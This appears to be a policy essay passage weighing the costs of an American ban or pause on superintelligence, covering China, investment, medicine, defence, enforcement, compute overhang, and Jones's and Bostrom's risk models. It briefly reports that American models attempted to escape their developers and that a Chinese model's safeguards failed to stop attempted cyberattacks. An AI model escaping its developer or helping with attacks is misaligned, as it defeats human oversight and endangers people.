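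Alexander replies that people who invoke China usually exaggerate the cost of safety rules. He estimates that the main American safety laws add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and that the next round of demands might add another 1%. Together, these would reduce a tenfold American advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. Selling advanced chips to China could reduce it to about twofold, yet some of the loudest opponents of safety rules support those sales. This is a good answer to critics of testing and disclosure rules, but it is not a defense of a ban. A law that stops training altogether would give up the whole advantage, and Alexander says that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one. He also accepts that the Chinese threat would be a relevant objection to rules that would substantially slow American AI.

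Campaigners for a ban reply that an uncontrollable superintelligence would not benefit the Chinese Communist Party either. If they are right, even a six-month delay is worthwhile. If control is difficult but possible, however, a more careful developer would be more likely to achieve it.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers are less careful than American ones, at least about misuse. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, and UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Publishing a model's weights also lets anyone remove its safeguards. But these tests measure how readily a model helps a dangerous user, not how likely it is to escape its developer, as American models did in the summer.

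## What an American ban would cost

If Chinese developers kept working towards superintelligence, Americans would bear most of the losses from a ban and get only part of the benefit. The size of those losses would depend on what Congress prohibited. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave ordinary and specialised AI legal, while a pause would also stop large training runs for models that nobody considers dangerous.

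The Sanders and Casar bill contains both a narrow ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI) and a pause, and critics often blame the ban for effects that only the pause would have. Sam Raus, for example, claims in the conservative site Townhall that a ban on ASI would stop AI models improving altogether. That is roughly true of the pause, but it would be true of a narrow ban only if its definition of ASI covered ordinary models, or if companies stopped improving their models early for fear of violating it.

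| Cost | Narrow ban on ASI | Pause on large training runs | Lost for good or delayed | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment and revenue | Low, unless companies stop early to be safe | High, and rising each year | Growth may catch up later, but income lost meanwhile is gone | Mostly the United States |
| Medicine and science | Whatever only ASI could discover | Slower progress with general models | Discoveries come later, too late for some patients | Everyone |
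| Defence | Nothing if nobody can control ASI, a great deal if somebody can | A growing disadvantage within about a year | Recoverable, unless a rival gains a lasting advantage | The United States and its allies |
| Enforcement | Officials judge unfinished research | Officials inspect large data centres | Lasts as long as the law does | The United States |

### Investment and revenue

The largest American technology companies planned to spend well over half a trillion dollars on capital projects in 2026, mostly on data centres and chips for AI, and the leading developers were taking in tens of billions of dollars a year. Neither figure measures the cost of a ban, because companies could go on selling their existing models under either law and would still need chips to run them. If a company cancelled a data centre, the money, electricity and builders would be available for other projects.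 The owners of half-finished sites would lose a lot of money, but much less than the industry planned to spend.

The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. He guessed that without the investment boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have let other industries make up about half the difference. Other industries need time to expand, though, so a sudden pause could still cause a recession.

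A pause would cost more each year it lasted. Suppose new AI models would raise American growth from 2% to 3% a year in an economy of $30 trillion. Without them, output would be about $0.3 trillion lower in the first year, $0.9 trillion lower in the third and $3.7 trillion lower in the tenth. If Congress lifted the pause after three years and the economy caught up, the country would still have lost nearly $1.9 trillion of income over those three years. American AI companies might also have lost customers for good, since a business that had rebuilt its software around a Chinese model would have little reason to switch back.

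A narrow ban would barely affect today's revenue. It would lower the share prices of companies whose investors expected them to own a superintelligence, but that fall is a poor measure of what the country would lose. If nobody can control such a system, the companies would never have made the profits their investors expected.

### Medicine and science

An American pause would affect specialised AI least. Leahy and Alfour credit AlphaFold and its successors with large breakthroughs in biology, and AlphaFold 2 used well under a thousandth of the computation at which the pause would begin. The benefits of general models would be harder to preserve. Mathematicians increasingly use AI agents, and programmers use AI for most of their work. Under a pause, American researchers would have to keep using the models of 2026, or switch to Chinese models once those were better.

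How much an American ban would delay cures depends on whether other countries slow down too. If they kept up the pace, their scientists would make many of the same discoveries, and American patients could eventually use the drugs. If the ban slowed the whole world, patients everywhere would wait. The more time a ban gives for safety work, the more it therefore delays medicine. A ban that rivals ignored would cause few deaths through such delays, but it would also protect few people.

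### Defence

The military cost of a narrow ban depends on whether anyone could control ASI, but a pause would weaken the United States either way. Leahy and Alfour point out that AI has already played a critical part in the wars in Ukraine and Iran, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos finds and exploits software flaws better than people can. American defenders could keep using Mythos during a pause, but it would protect them less once Chinese models had overtaken it. Raus shares this worry about cyberdefence but does not estimate the damage.

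Continuing development also carries security risks. Leahy and Alfour complain that American companies publish key techniques, do not follow the security rules that bind arms makers, and hire staff without security clearances. A pause would reduce leaks because there would be fewer new secrets to lose. Congress could also reduce them by tightening security, which would cost far less than a pause.

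An exemption for the armed forces would limit the military loss. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that it could move AI work from companies into the military, where the public sees less of it. He expects more emphasis on destructive uses, perhaps less competent safety work, and a greater risk that someone uses AI to stage a coup. A ban meant to keep superintelligence from overthrowing the government could then leave the most advanced systems with the military, which is best placed to stage a coup.

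### Monitoring and criminal law

Inspectors can enforce a pause by watching large data centres, but to enforce a narrow ban they have to judge unfinished research. Some scientists would probably avoid lawful projects that come close to what the ban forbids, for fear of prison. A narrow ban may therefore intrude more than a pause on the people it covers, even though it would cost the economy less.

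Bostrom fears that the control apparatus needed for a pause could push society towards totalitarianism. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that a ban on AI research would intrude on ordinary life no more than nuclear controls do. This reply assumes that the world acts while cutting-edge AI still needs huge numbers of specialised chips, and that governments also stop chips and algorithms from improving.

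If they did not, enforcement would become much more intrusive. If better methods halved the required computation every year, as in the earlier example, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 10²² in ten years. A gaming computer that performs a hundred trillion operations a second could do that in about three years, and ten such computers could do it in four months, if they had enough memory. The government probably could not monitor every gaming computer in the country.

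Stopping better training methods would mean restricting what researchers write, since an improvement often consists of a paper and some code. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects computer source code as speech. American law does forbid publishing nuclear weapon designs, but that comparison doesn't settle the free speech concern, because most physicists never need those designs, while almost everyone who works on AI could use a cheaper way to train a model.

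### Overhang

Ending a pause could be dangerous if chips and better methods had built up in the meantime. Suppose that every year a developer's stock of chips doubles and better methods double what each chip can achieve. Its effective computing power then grows fourfold a year. If it stops training new models for three years and restarts at full scale, its next model will use 64 times as much effective computing power as its last one, and nobody will have studied the models that would have come in between. Bostrom adds that society would have had no chance to adapt to those weaker systems first.

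In this example, a limit on buying chips during the pause would reduce the jump from 64-fold to eightfold, and restrictions on research into methods would reduce it further. But companies also need new chips to serve more customers with existing models, so a limit would add to the economic cost. It would also be hard to maintain in one country, because chipmakers would sell to buyers elsewhere.

If China continued training, its developers would use their chips as they arrived, and the overhang would build up only in the United States. The large jump that would make an American restart dangerous would also help American companies regain the lead, so Congress might be reluctant to limit it.

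### Jones on how much risk growth is worth

Some economists and philosophers have asked whether AI's benefits could justify a risk of extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) began with an AI that raises consumption by 10% for each year people use it but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of death is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% people gain by using the AI. At a 2% risk, the equivalent loss is 12%, so they should stop using it immediately.

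People value their lives more as they grow richer, so even the 1% risk eventually stops being worthwhile. How soon depends on γ, the number economists use to describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Jones found that people should then use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, wealth can raise well-being only up to a limit, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction.

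In a second model, people face a single risk at the start and receive permanently faster growth if they survive. The alternative is ordinary growth of 2% a year. Jones calculated the largest risk worth taking:

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10% and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

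When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because people are already fairly close to the most well-being that wealth can provide. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because people in this model weigh extra years of life directly against the chance of dying early. Halving the death rate raises their life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

Caring more about future generations makes people more cautious if AI brings only wealth. When they discount the future less, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 3.1% if γ is 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because future generations would live longer too.

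These results overstate the case against a narrow ban, since Jones compares AI with no AI at all. A country that banned only ASI would keep whatever growth ordinary AI provided, so it would give up less and should accept less risk. His models also assume a single decision-maker who can remove all the danger by stopping, which the United States could not do. Suppose γ is 2, AI brings only growth, and an American ban reduces the total risk from 15% to 10%. A cutoff of 4.9% means that life without the AI is worth 95.1% as much as life with it. Racing then scores 0.85, the chance of survival, and the ban scores 0.90 × 0.951, or 0.856, so the ban barely wins. If AI also halved the death rate, the ban would score 0.64 and lose badly, unless Americans could benefit from medicines developed abroad.

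Poorer people gain more from extra consumption, so by Jones's reasoning they should accept more risk than Americans do. A government in a poor country could believe every American warning and still refuse to copy the ban.

Jones left out the possibility of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden (2024) added this option in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. He later found an error in his code, and in the corrected version a pause is the best choice under some assumptions.

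### Bostrom on the deaths that delay would allow

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a safe superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. In his simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and another 1,400 with a safe one. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, life expectancy rises as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or *x* is below about 97%. If a safe superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

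Bostrom has said that he does not mean a 97% risk would be acceptable, only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below it. His next model lets people wait while safety research reduces the danger. They should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ is the present yearly death rate of 1/40, m₁ is the later rate of 1/1,400, and r is the rate at which the danger is falling. The table applies his formula to three rates of safety progress:

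| Fall in the risk each year | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

In Bostrom's model, waiting to launch is pointless when safety progress is slow, unless the danger is extreme, and soon becomes unnecessary when progress is fast. With progress of 10% a year, the best time to launch comes while the system still has nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. In versions where people avoid gambles and care less about the distant future, the waits are longer, but the risk at launch is only somewhat lower.

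In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for speeding up AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The strongest reason for that reaction is that Bostrom counts only people alive today. If extinction also matters because it prevents future generations from existing, people should wait much longer, and Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile on that view. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the narrower view all things considered, but thinks it may form part of a better one.

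How the paper's argument applies to an American ban depends on how long the ban would delay superintelligence. The earlier examples of a Chinese follower involved delays of six months and 42 months. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 31 million people would die during the shorter delay and 217 million during the longer one. In a world of 8.3 billion people, the shorter delay would save more lives than are lost during it if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by about 0.4 percentage points. The longer delay would have to lower that chance by about 2.6 points. The reductions actually needed are smaller, because no superintelligence could prevent every death from its first day.

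Bostrom would also put the pause at a different stage. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, when they can test that system and use it to help with the research. He therefore advises fast development followed by a short pause before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Sanders and Casar would stop development before that stage. Bostrom prefers that a leading developer use some of its own lead to take precautions, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could become permanent even if the government had promised a short one. He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

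### An illustrative break-even

A government could also compare the cost of a ban with the lives it might save by expressing both in dollars. American agencies make such comparisons using the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of dying. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now sets it at $14.2 million. The United States had nearly 342 million people in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), so this method values their lives at about $4,860 trillion in total.

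Suppose, for illustration, that a ban costs $1 trillion a year. Dividing that by $4,860 trillion gives about 0.021%, so the ban is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance that everyone dies by at least 0.021 percentage points, or about one in 4,900. A narrow ban that cost $200 billion a year would have to lower it by only 0.004 points. Counting foreign lives would reduce both thresholds.

A fall of 0.021 percentage points may be a large share of the danger, depending on how great the danger is. The ban has to remove a fifth of the risk if the chance of extinction is 1% over the next decade, or about 0.1% a year, but only a little more than a hundredth if the chance is 15% over the decade.

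In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) used similar reasoning to argue for spending on safety. He noted that Americans gave up about 4% of their national income during the Covid-19 pandemic, which threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of them. In his main example, the risk from AI is 1% over ten years and spending can remove up to half of it. On those assumptions, the country should spend 15.8% of its income on safety every year, far more than the trillion dollars in the illustration.

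But the best amount to spend was zero in a third of his simulations, usually because the risk was small or the spending did little to reduce it. In the main example, it falls to zero if people can remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half. An American ban could easily be that ineffective if most of the danger came from projects abroad. If the ban moved work to less careful developers, it could increase the risk, and the high value of life would then be a reason to oppose it.

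Falling behind a rival could also cause harm that the break-even figure leaves out. Suppose the ban adds one percentage point a year to the chance that China comes to dominate the United States, and Americans consider such domination a tenth as bad as everyone dying. The added harm equals 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk, nearly five times the original break-even figure. The ban might delay medical treatments too. If those treatments would have saved 70,000 Americans a year, a little over 2% of annual deaths, the original break-even figure would double, because 70,000 lives at $14.2 million each are worth about $1 trillion.

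### Whether the public would pay

Pollsters have rarely, if ever, asked Americans whether they would accept these drawbacks of a ban if China kept developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's poll found that most people want superintelligence to wait until it is proven safe, but the question was about a halt that applied to everyone. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted rules for AI safety even if the technology developed more slowly, but such rules are a much smaller sacrifice than a ban.

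A 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach over moving as fast as possible to make the United States the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Respondents could have chosen it because they wanted protection from China, and would not necessarily accept falling behind China.

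A better question would include a price and the condition that China was continuing to develop superintelligence. A ban that cost $1 trillion a year would come to about $2,900 per American, or nearly $12,000 for a family of four.
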